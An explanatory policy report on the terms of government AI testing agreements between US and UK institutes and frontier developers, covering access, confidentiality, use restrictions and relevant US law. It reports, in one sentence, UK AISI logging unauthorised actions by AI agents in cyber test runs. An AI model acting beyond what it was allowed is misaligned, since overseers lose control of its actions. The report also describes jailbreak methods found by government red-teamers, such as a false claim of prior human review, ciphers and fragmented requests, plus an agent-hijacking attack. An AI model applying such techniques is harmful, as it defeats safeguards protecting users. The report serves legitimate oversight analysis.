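# Use restrictions in government AI testing agreements with frontier developers

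## What are government AI testing agreements, and what would a use restriction cover?

In a government AI testing agreement, an AI developer gives a government body access to its models so that the body's staff can test what the models can do and how well their safeguards hold. The companies involved are frontier developers, whose models are among the most capable at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have each signed such an agreement with the US government, and OpenAI and Anthropic also work with a British institute. The companies signed voluntarily, and most of the agreements remain unpublished. A use restriction is a term that limits the purposes for which the government may use what it receives or discovers.

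Much of the testing takes place before a model is released. Testers measure how far the model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon. They also attack its safeguards, meaning the training and filters that should make it refuse such requests. Testing at this stage lets the company change the safeguards before launch. A pre-release evaluation is not a licence. The UK government wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that its evaluators would not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release one.

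### The two institutes

The British body was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed weapons development, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as concerns and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. It also named partners in defence, policing and cyber security. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. In July 2026 the government broke up the institute's parent department and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that serves the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. UK AISI now describes its mission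 as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

After President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to advance the science of AI safety. In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's first agreements with developers, which were memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

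By October 2026 the agency had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as Reuters calls it in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general and comes from Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026. The order also led NASA to start rewording its communications, as Friesen notes in *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), a page NASA has since updated.

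The institute's mission expanded when it was renamed. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also assesses international competition in AI, coordinates with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and represents US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. Its staff have lately been reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

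CAISI is small for the amount of work it has. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a summer 2026 article, put its funding for the year at about $15 million. UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

### Why developers cooperate with testers who cannot compel them

Neither institute can make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change that. Transformer observed that in the United States, nobody at the companies or in the federal government is legally required to listen to CAISI.

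Events in September 2026 showed how much testing depends on that goodwill. Early in the month, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to UK AISI, as Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The model was available only to selected US organisations. British officials were worried, according to the Financial Times account that Ticong summarised in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), but they could not order Anthropic to submit it. Later that month, the White House asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, because the US government changed its position. The Straits Times reported the reversal in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*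 (2026).

This lack of power is partly deliberate. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its institute "is not a regulator", and that the government could not develop effective regulation until it better understood the technology, which the institute was meant to help it do. It said the work should be done inside government because external evaluations ought to be independent of commercial pressure, and because tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. Companies that hire outside experts to attack their filters cannot easily hire people who know what a state weapons programme would find useful.

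Developers cite the same expertise when they explain why they cooperate. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, and describes weaknesses that government testers found and Anthropic's engineers fixed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) adds that outside analysis builds trust in its products and that the arrangement lets the company share "the state of frontier technology with the government". Both are company announcements that focus on successes, but their details show that the companies benefited. OpenAI, for example, counted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from UK AISI during one collaboration. Avoiding compulsory testing may be another motive, though neither company mentions it.

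### What the government receives, and what it makes for itself

Developers give testers access to the model, often in a form that customers never see. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May 2026 announcement of the Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreements, developers "frequently" give the US institute models with reduced or removed safeguards. When a model refuses a dangerous question, the tester can't tell whether the model could have answered it. Anthropic therefore supplied a range of versions, from unprotected to fully guarded, so that testers could develop an attack against the unprotected model and then refine it against successive defences. For UK AISI, OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

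Along with access, developers have given government testers confidential information about their safeguards. Anthropic shared its safeguard architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities and its detailed content policies, including the specific requests it prohibits. It also showed testers live scores from its classifiers, separate programs that assess whether an exchange is dangerous. OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal guidance on biological misuse and let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor for it. OpenAI acknowledged that real attackers would have none of this. The information makes testing faster, but it also means the testers know more about how to defeat the safeguards than almost anyone outside the company.

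Testing also produces results that, unlike everything described above, don't come from the company. These include scores, transcripts, weaknesses, working attack methods and the testers' conclusions. In July 2025, CAISI's experts examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two security flaws that they at first thought harmless. They then found a way to combine the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Until the fix, CAISI, a US government office, had a working attack on a widely used product.

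UK AISI researchers logged 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. Ticong reported that a review of the institute's transcripts was still pending weeks later.

A clause that protects "information the company discloses" adequately covers the safeguard documents. But unless the agreement explicitly addresses test results, it is debatable whether the clause also covers an attack that government staff devised with the help of those documents.

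### Four kinds of limit

Suppose an institute finds a way past a developer's filter for biological-weapons questions. An agreement could limit what happens next in four ways. The terms in the table are invented for illustration.

| Limit on | What it controls | Example of a term |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The purposes the finding may serve | The institute may use the finding only to help the developer repair the filter. |
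| Onward sharing | Who else may receive it | The institute may not pass the finding to another agency. |
| Retention | How long the institute may keep it | The institute must delete its transcripts after 90 days. |
| Publication | What the public may learn, and when | The institute may publish only once the developer has repaired the filter. |

Publication is strictly the widest form of onward sharing, but the two need separate terms because information can spread widely within government without becoming public. The US institute convenes a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), and NIST says experts from across government regularly use it to give feedback on evaluations. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, and its original members included the Defense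 Department and the National Security Agency. A ban on publication alone would still allow the institute to brief all of these agencies.

The government can also limit publication. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The halt does not seem to have been total, since NIST lists a later item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from that August.

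A retention limit sets a date by which the institute must delete a transcript, after which nobody can consult it for any purpose. People who read the transcript will still remember what was in it, so deletion protects long technical records better than it protects a simple trick.

### Keeping a secret and still putting it to a new use

A use restriction limits what people may do with information they receive. It differs from a promise of confidentiality, which limits who may know the information, and either can exist without the other. Commercial nondisclosure agreements often contain both a promise not to reveal the information and a promise to use it only for a stated purpose, so the two are easy to treat as one.

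Suppose an official studies a developer's safeguard documents to plan a test. Months later, her office helps another department choose an AI system, and she designs the trial around the weak points she remembers from the documents. The developer loses the contract. She has kept the promise of confidentiality, since nobody new has learned what the documents say, but she has used the information for a purpose other than the one the company provided it for. The company could object only if the agreement limited how the information could be used as well as who could see it. Even then, the company might never find out, because a new use inside the same office may leave no trace, whereas a leak gives the information to an outsider who may reveal it.

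The example is close to the US institute's actual duties. NIST lists a memorandum between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's buying, to support AI evaluation at the procurement stage. So the same office helps developers repair their products, assesses the competitive position of American AI and supports the evaluation of systems that the government may buy. Moving a developer's confidential material from one of these tasks to another would involve no disclosure outside the institute, though this does not show that anyone has done so.

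An agreement could instead allow wide sharing but restrict use. For example, UK AISI could pass a finding to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on condition that the centre used it only to defend systems. This would suit an institute that exists partly to inform others. The UK government planned from the start to share findings, where appropriate, with regulators, companies, foreign partners and the public.

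### One finding, several uses

The distinction matters more for security findings than for, say, a company's sales figures, because the same finding can serve conflicting purposes. The purpose both sides publicise is fixing vulnerabilities. For example, after government testers found a general method of evading its defences, Anthropic restructured its safeguard system instead of patching only that vulnerability.

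Before the repair, the same method would work for anyone who had it. If CAISI had given its attack on ChatGPT Agent to an intelligence agency instead of to OpenAI, the agency could in principle have taken control of the computer systems that a user's agent had access to. A purchasing department might treat the same report as a reason to prefer a competitor.

A regulator might treat a test result as grounds for an order. In 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, but its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer. The episode is therefore weak evidence that test results led to an order. It does show that the department has power over the companies CAISI tests, so a developer that hands over an unprotected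 model to get help fixing flaws has reason to ask what else the results could be used for.

Fixing a flaw quickly removes only some of these concerns. After OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in ChatGPT Agent, the attack was of little use to an attacker, but a buyer or regulator could still consult the report to see how the product had failed. Findings about capability stay relevant for longer. If testers establish that a model can plan a serious cyber-attack, the developer can put better safeguards around that ability, but the finding remains informative for as long as the model exists.

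A use restriction that let governments use test findings only to fix developers' systems would be too strict for the institutes. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes two purposes for the work, helping developers strengthen their systems and giving governments a better understanding of AI's risks. The second is hard to limit, because governments seek to understand a risk so that they can act on it. A workable restriction would have to specify which actions governments may take based on the findings.

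## What do the US agreements with AI developers say, and what do they omit?

Nobody seems to have published or leaked the full text of any of the US institute's agreements with the five developers. Public information about the terms comes from two NIST announcements, a few remarks by executives and spokespeople, and the blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described the testing. These sources cover what the companies hand over fairly well, but contain very little about what the government may do with its findings, how long it may keep them, or how either side can leave an agreement.

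### The memoranda of August 2024

On August 29, 2024, NIST announced that the US AI Safety Institute had signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Such memoranda are written statements of what two parties intend to do together, often without legal force. According to NIST, each memorandum set up a framework that would give the institute "access to major new models" before and after their release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

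The official description of the terms ends there, and its key words are vague. NIST did not define "major", so it is unclear whether the term covers a cheaper version of an existing model or a model that the company uses only internally. "Prior to" release could mean a month before or an afternoon before. "Access" could mean an account on the company's servers or a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which the institute could run on government machines. A company can switch off an account at any time, but it has to trust the recipient to delete a copy of the weights. OpenAI later said it had disabled its ban system for British testers, which suggests that they, at least, worked on OpenAI's servers.

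NIST also described the purposes of the evaluations broadly. It wrote that they would further its own work on AI through "exploratory research", so from the start the institute expected to learn from them as well as to help the companies fix their products. NIST also wrote that the evaluations would build on President Biden's executive order on AI and on voluntary commitments that developers had made to the White House. President Trump rescinded the Biden order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

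The companies added little at the time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that his company had agreed to "pre-release testing of our future models", as quoted in SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. Read literally, his phrase covers every future model, while NIST's covers only major ones, but a post on X is poor evidence of which models the agreement covers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, stressed the institute's expertise and the value of rigorous tests before wide deployment in an emailed statement quoted in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. In these statements, neither man mentioned limits on what the government could do with the results.

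FedScoop also recalled that the British institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and had passed the results to the US institute under an agreement between the two institutes. That was two months before NIST announced any agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic knew about the transfer and disclosed it in a blog post, but the case shows that the US institute could receive results about a developer's model by a route that the developer's own US memorandum might not cover.

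### What the companies said they gave, and what the testers found

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of a year's work with the American and British institutes. By then, both companies had given the institutes internal documents about their defences and models without safeguards. The accounts are the most detailed public evidence of what happens under the agreements, but neither sets out the agreements' terms.

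Anthropic wrote that the testing took place under "our respective agreements with CAISI and AISI", which confirms that it has a separate agreement with each institute. The work began as consultation and later included access at several stages of a model's development. Testers concentrated on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which it uses to catch jailbreaks, meaning prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. They examined several versions on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic deployed those models, and continued afterwards.

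Some of the weaknesses the testers found were simple. A prompt that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed the exchange could bypass a classifier completely, and Anthropic patched this. Testers also hid harmful requests in ciphers, or split them into harmless-looking fragments scattered through a longer text, and Anthropic improved its detection in response. The testers then built software that automatically refines weak attacks, and used it to produce an effective universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to improve its defences when it published its account. It did not specify which institute made each finding.

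OpenAI's work with CAISI began with evaluations of its models' capabilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and later expanded to the security of OpenAI's products. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent so that its experts could learn how the system worked, and they attacked it after release. The attack they found would have let an intruder control the computers that the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

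UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again, with meetings about once a week. Among other problems, the testers found configuration errors that let malicious content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed some problems in its code and others by changing how it enforced its policies or by retraining classifiers. OpenAI reported that, by the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. UK AISI's experts could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many warnings, so a real attacker's account would probably have been banned before they found one.

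The two companies' accounts contain a few hints about the terms. Anthropic wrote that it gave its internal documents to "trusted government red-teamers" (testers who play the attacker), which may mean that only selected officials could see them. OpenAI's word "expanded" shows that the scope of testing can grow within a year, but not whether the parties signed an amendment or simply agreed by email. CAISI reported its attack on ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI immediately, but OpenAI did not say whether CAISI had promised to.

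OpenAI also wrote that hands-on experience with its systems helps partner governments develop best practices for the whole industry. This use goes beyond fixing OpenAI's own products, since the advice would also help its competitors, and OpenAI presented it as a benefit. Similarly, an institute that kept the attack software testers built against Anthropic's classifiers could use it against another company's model or develop it further against Anthropic's. Anthropic did not discuss who keeps the software.

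Two weeks later the US government gave its own reason for the work. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says that President Trump had tasked CAISI with working with developers "to actively protect the private sector from AI security risks", and that CAISI had completed the evaluations in partnership with UK AISI. It does not give the conditions under which the two institutes exchanged findings. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists CAISI among the company's outside testers, also without giving any terms.

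### The renegotiation and the agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST also wrote in the announcement that CAISI had "renegotiated" its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's programme for AI policy. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed that those partnerships were with OpenAI and Anthropic, and described them as "ongoing", with "updated MOUs".

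The spokesperson's remark confirms that the current documents with OpenAI and Anthropic are still memoranda of understanding. NIST called the three new ones "agreements" and did not specify their form. They could be memoranda too, or they could be cooperative research and development agreements, a type of contract that federal law sets out in detail.

The changes made in the renegotiation are unknown. The parties may only have replaced the institute's old name and removed references to an executive order no longer in force, or they may equally have rewritten the terms on who sees test results. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, summarised the changes as reflecting "Trump administration priorities", a fair reading of NIST's sentence that adds no information about the terms. NIST also gave no date for the renegotiation, so it is unclear which version of the agreements covered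 the work that the companies described in September 2025.

The announcement gives more detail about the three new agreements, but some of its sentences describe CAISI's usual practices rather than the agreements themselves. NIST wrote that developers "frequently" supply models with weakened safeguards, but did not say whether any of them has to. NIST also wrote that evaluators from across government "may participate in evaluations", but did not attribute this to the agreements. It could be a clause that the companies accepted or a practice that CAISI adopted by itself. Either way, NIST did not explain whether a visiting evaluator has to follow CAISI's confidentiality rules after returning to his or her own agency.

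NIST wrote that the agreements "support testing in classified environments" and that the drafters made them flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. "Support" presumably means at least that the developers consented to such testing. The wording leaves unclear whether a developer can refuse in a particular case or is allowed to learn the results. If officials classify a finding, they can't lawfully share it with an engineer who has no security clearance, even if that engineer would have to fix the flaw.

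NIST also said that the agreements support information sharing, which leads to "voluntary product improvements" and gives the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of "the state of international AI competition". The word "voluntary" implies that a company doesn't have to fix what CAISI finds. The mention of competition is new. In 2024, NIST wrote about safety, research and trustworthy development. The 2026 announcement also leaves out the British institute, which was prominent in the 2024 one. NIST said in 2024 that the US institute would receive access to models, but in 2026 it referred more broadly to "government evaluation" of unreleased models.

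By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Some of those models may never reach the public, but CAISI would still have findings about them and about any later models their developers built from them.

Microsoft wrote in a blog post from the same day, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), that it had signed agreements with both CAISI and UK AISI to test its models, assess safeguards and help reduce risks to national security and large-scale public safety. It would also develop shared datasets and testing workflows with CAISI, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Test questions that Microsoft's staff helped to write would be just as useful for examining a Google model, but neither side has published the terms that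 determine whether CAISI may use them that way.

Microsoft announced its American and British agreements together, so the US text probably doesn't forbid parallel testing abroad. According to The Straits Times, the administration also requested in September 2026 that developers keep new models from UK AISI. It would hardly have needed to ask if the agreements had already let it require this.

The Commerce Department later removed the May announcement from its website without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*, which drew on Reuters reporting. The Next Web took the removal as a sign of disagreement inside the government, which may be right. Deleting a web page doesn't cancel an agreement, however, and Axios and MeriTalk had already quoted the announcement's main passages.

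### An inventory of the terms

The table sorts the public evidence about each term. "Statement" means an official body described the term directly. "Hint" means a remark or a practice makes some version of the term likely.

| Term | Evidence | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Statement | NIST in 2024: major new models, before and after release. NIST in 2026: evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and other research. |
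| Purpose | Statement | NIST in 2026: product improvement, government understanding of capabilities and of international competition. No list of forbidden uses. |
| Retention | Nothing | |
| Onward sharing | Hint | NIST in 2026: evaluators from across government may take part. NIST in 2025: CAISI worked in partnership with UK AISI. |
| Publication | Statement, by an outside body | Congressional Research Service: the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. |
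| Classified use | Statement | NIST in 2026: the agreements support testing in classified environments. |
| Duty to fix flaws | Hint | NIST in 2026: product improvements are "voluntary". |
| Duration | Hint | A spokesperson quoted by Axios: the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships are "ongoing". |
| Termination | Nothing | |

A statement of purpose is weaker than a use restriction. Agreements often open with a paragraph on what the parties hope to achieve, and a separate clause may or may not confine the recipient to those aims. If the 2026 texts do confine CAISI to the purposes that NIST listed, the limit would be loose, because "a clear understanding in government" of AI capabilities could justify briefing almost any department. It would still bar an intelligence agency from using an unrepaired flaw to break into a foreign user's computer, because that would neither improve a product nor inform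 officials about AI. If the purposes appear only in an opening paragraph, even that use might not breach the agreement.

CAISI has not announced any retention rules, such as deadlines for deleting unprotected models and attack transcripts, though it may well have them in the agreements or in its own security rules. According to The Next Web, several federal officials have questioned whether the government should have early access to frontier models at all, because foreign spies might target it. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on testing advanced models for cyber capabilities, warning that federal systems would concentrate sensitive model details in one place. Deletion deadlines would reduce that risk.

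In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service (CRS) wrote that NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for "public transparency" about the testing and left out some frontier developers. This is limited evidence of what the contracts say, because the only words CRS quoted from the agreements come from the 2024 press release, and it did not mention having seen the memoranda. It may have inferred that the agreements lack a transparency term because none was announced. CRS also discussed only Anthropic and OpenAI, although CAISI had announced three more agreements two months earlier.

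Events in 2026 suggest that the analysts were right in practice. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the reported halt to CAISI's publications, asking them to let the research appear "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In November, an Associated Press story on ABC News still described the institute as having stopped publishing, and noted that Congress had been asking why since August. If the agreements had promised the public a report on each test, halting publication would have broken that promise, and no developer seems to have complained of a breach.

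Budd's examples of valuable CAISI publications were evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. CAISI needed no agreement to test those models or write about them, so its DeepSeek publications don't indicate what it may publish about an American developer's unreleased model.

The original memoranda lasted at most 20 months before the parties replaced or amended them. "Ongoing" could describe an agreement with no end date or one that the parties renew every year. Nobody has described how much notice a company must give to withdraw, or whether the institute must then return documents and delete models. Participation is voluntary, so a company can stop sending new models at any time, but stopping does not affect the material it has already sent.

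### Attempts to obtain documents

In August 2026, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, made the best-known attempt to obtain government documents on AI testing. It filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public ask US federal agencies for records. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covers the text of the voluntary review framework that agencies had written under Executive Order 14409, the names of the companies taking part and the legal basis. Protect Democracy did not ask for CAISI's agreements or send the request to NIST. One recipient, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is in the Commerce Department, as NIST is, but it is a separate body that administers export controls.

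The agencies did not produce the records, and Protect Democracy sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture" of the programme. It quotes a White House official who told reporters that some things were unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known outlet, but it worked from the government's index of the records, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* independently reported the refusal. The index lists the seven-page framework, a draft executive order and 28 messages to AI companies about which customers could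 have early access to a model. By that description, none of the records is a testing agreement between CAISI and a developer.

The refusal therefore does not show what the memoranda say, but it does suggest how the government might respond to a request for them. The government withheld the framework partly on national security grounds, even though an official had implied that it was unclassified, and withheld the messages to companies partly as confidential commercial information. NIST could try the second argument to withhold an agreement with a named company. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed.

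NIST sometimes releases records about its AI work. Feathers (2024), in *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, requested the minutes of a consortium that advised the AI Safety Institute, and NIST sent him documents. A request for the memoranda themselves might at least produce a redacted copy. If anyone has made such a request, the result doesn't seem to be public.

### How much to infer from the gaps

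NIST's May 2026 announcement is about 300 words long, including a quotation from CAISI's director. Agencies write such announcements to publicize a deal and its benefits, and they seldom mention clauses on deleting data or giving notice. A term's absence from the announcement is therefore weak evidence that the agreement lacks it. NIST's published template for research agreements with companies is a better guide to what its lawyers usually include, though it can't show what they included here.

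The companies' own accounts show how much an announcement can omit. In August 2024 NIST did not mention models without safeguards, internal policy documents or live classifier scores, yet a year later Anthropic had provided all three. Anthropic's lawyers are very unlikely to have let a record of its known vulnerabilities leave the company without some protection for its confidentiality. That protection could come from the memorandum, a separate nondisclosure agreement or the laws that forbid officials to reveal trade secrets. There is less reason to infer a use restriction, because a company that mainly fears leaks may bargain hard over who sees its documents but hardly at all over what officials do with them.

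Comparisons between the two announcements have a similar weakness. Classified testing appears in the 2026 announcement but not in the 2024 one. The parties may have added it when they renegotiated, or the earlier memoranda may already have allowed it and the Biden administration, which was presenting the work as safety research, saw no reason to mention it.

These omissions are still weak evidence that the agreements don't strictly limit how officials can use working attacks on the companies' products. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published long pieces arguing that giving government testers deep access had made their products safer. Customers might worry about officials holding such attacks, so it would have been natural for either company to mention a strict limit on their use. But the agreements may be confidential, or the companies may not have wanted to imply distrust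 of a government partner.

What NIST wrote about the agreements is better evidence of their terms than what it left out. An agreement meant partly to inform the government about capabilities and international competition almost certainly allows officials to do more than help the developer fix its product. It could still ban specific uses, such as using an unrepaired flaw in an intelligence operation or passing a company's documents to officials who buy software. Nothing that NIST or the companies have published makes such a ban more or less likely.

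## What do NIST's published terms and US law say about company information?

NIST has published standard terms it offers to other organisations. These terms are evidence of its practice, but they don't show what OpenAI or Anthropic signed. Several federal laws also protect company information whatever an agreement says. These laws mostly restrict disclosure and put almost no limits on how officials may use the information inside the government, so a company that wants such limits has to negotiate them.

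### The consortium's terms

In December 2023, NIST published a template agreement for members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, the advisory group whose minutes Feathers later obtained. More than 280 organisations joined the consortium. The template was a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which Congress created for joint research between federal laboratories and outside parties.

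That template is no longer current. In May 2026, NIST (2026) renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and revised its research scope. It then sent existing members amendments to their agreements. NIST makes the new template available to applicants who qualify, but warns them that it won't treat anything in their application letters as proprietary, so a company has no promise of confidentiality from NIST until it signs.

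Some of the amended terms appear in NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026. Each organisation's agreement must name everyone who takes part, even informally. Members may describe their role publicly only in a fixed paragraph that NIST wrote, and must send NIST any op-ed for clearance. These terms do not restrict what NIST does.

The fixed paragraph also includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". The consortium's agreement is therefore a limited guide to the testing memoranda. Consortium members contribute expertise, data or models to shared research on measurement, whereas a frontier developer gives CAISI an unreleased product to attack.

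### A NIST agreement for testing AI systems

Another published NIST agreement, the *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement*, is closer to the developers' situation because it is for companies that let NIST test their chatbots. The test scenarios, such as "Meal Planner" and "TV Spoilers", have lower stakes than CAISI's work, but the testers do attack the chatbots' safeguards. The chatbot stays on the company's servers, and NIST receives software and login credentials to connect to it.

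| Clause | What the ARIA agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Exploratory research, and not "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes" |
| Confidential material | The connecting software and credentials are proprietary. The chatbot's replies are not. |
| Permitted use | NIST "shall only use" the proprietary material for the research project. |
| Who may have it | NIST may not redistribute the proprietary material except as the agreement allows. Contractors may run the test website. |
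| Publication | NIST may publish anonymised replies, logs and scores, along with its own analysis. |
| Destruction | NIST deletes the proprietary material within 60 days of the project's end, but may keep one copy. |
| Duration | The agreement expires on February 1, 2027. |
| Termination | Either side may leave on 30 days' notice. NIST may go on using replies generated before then. |

The words "shall only use" create a use restriction. If NIST used the credentials to help another agency choose a chatbot, it would breach the agreement even if nobody outside NIST saw them. NIST's lawyers are thus willing to accept such a restriction in an AI testing agreement, which makes it somewhat more likely that OpenAI and Anthropic could have obtained one. Both companies had more to protect than the maker of a meal planner, and NIST badly wanted access to their models.

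However, the restriction covers only what the company hands over. NIST may use the test results for any purpose, publish them and share them with other companies in the programme. The company may release only its own chatbot's replies from the logs. A frontier developer would be unlikely to accept terms that let CAISI publish a working attack. But an agreement with a much tighter publication clause could easily still set strict rules for the company's material and loose ones for the government's findings.

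The ARIA agreement also identifies confidential material by type, so the company doesn't have to mark anything. Many commercial agreements protect only documents that the sender has marked as confidential, and an engineer who forgets the label can lose the protection. NIST's staff keep their legal rights to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, so the company can't use the contract to prevent such reports.

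### What NIST has told its advisers about the memoranda

In March 2026 slides for an outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's memoranda of understanding with frontier labs, UK AISI and the General Services Administration. It separately listed CRADAs and data transfer agreements with research organisations such as RAND and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The slides predate the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so they don't show what form those agreements took.

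According to the slides, the memoranda give CAISI "privileged access" to models before and after deployment. They waive the companies' terms of service, so testers may try to jailbreak a model without breaching them. They also provide for "confidential sharing of evaluation results" to improve safeguards and develop evaluation methods.

This is more specific than either of NIST's press releases, and it suggests that the memoranda include some kind of confidentiality term. But it is a summary on a slide that covers two government bodies as well as the labs, so some features may not appear in every memorandum. NIST also didn't specify whether the two purposes are the only ones allowed.

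Another slide in the same presentation suggests wider use. One goal of the TRAINS taskforce, which CAISI chairs, is to distribute findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space". The National Security Agency is a member, and its mission includes gathering foreign intelligence. NIST may have meant findings about Chinese models, which CAISI can test without anyone's agreement, but the slide doesn't exclude findings about American models.

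### The CRADA statute

The difference between a memorandum and a CRADA matters because Congress gave companies that sign a CRADA special protection for their information. Section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code sets the rules for these agreements, in which a federal laboratory contributes staff, equipment or other resources, but no money, to specified research, and the outside party contributes resources of its own.

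A testing memorandum could fit that description, since CAISI contributes experts and the developer contributes a model. A developer might therefore argue that its memorandum is effectively a CRADA. But Congress requires agencies to keep a record of every agreement they make under the section, and NIST apparently puts the memoranda in a different category. A company would be unwise to rely on the statute unless its memorandum refers to it.

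Where the statute applies, it bars the government, with no time limit, from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial or financial information obtained from the company through the research.

Congress didn't specify whether "disclosed" includes telling another agency. In a clause on patent licences in the same section, it wrote that the government shall not "publicly disclose" such information. A company could argue that "disclosed" on its own must therefore cover more than publication. The government could reply that agencies may normally share information with each other unless Congress has clearly forbidden it, a principle the Justice Department has applied to other secrecy laws.

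The statute places no similar limit on use. Its provisions on use mostly favour the government. If a company's employee invents something during the project, the company can keep the patent but normally has to give the government a permanent free licence to use the invention for "research or other Government purposes". A developer whose engineer invented a new safeguard while working with CAISI could therefore have to license it to every federal agency.

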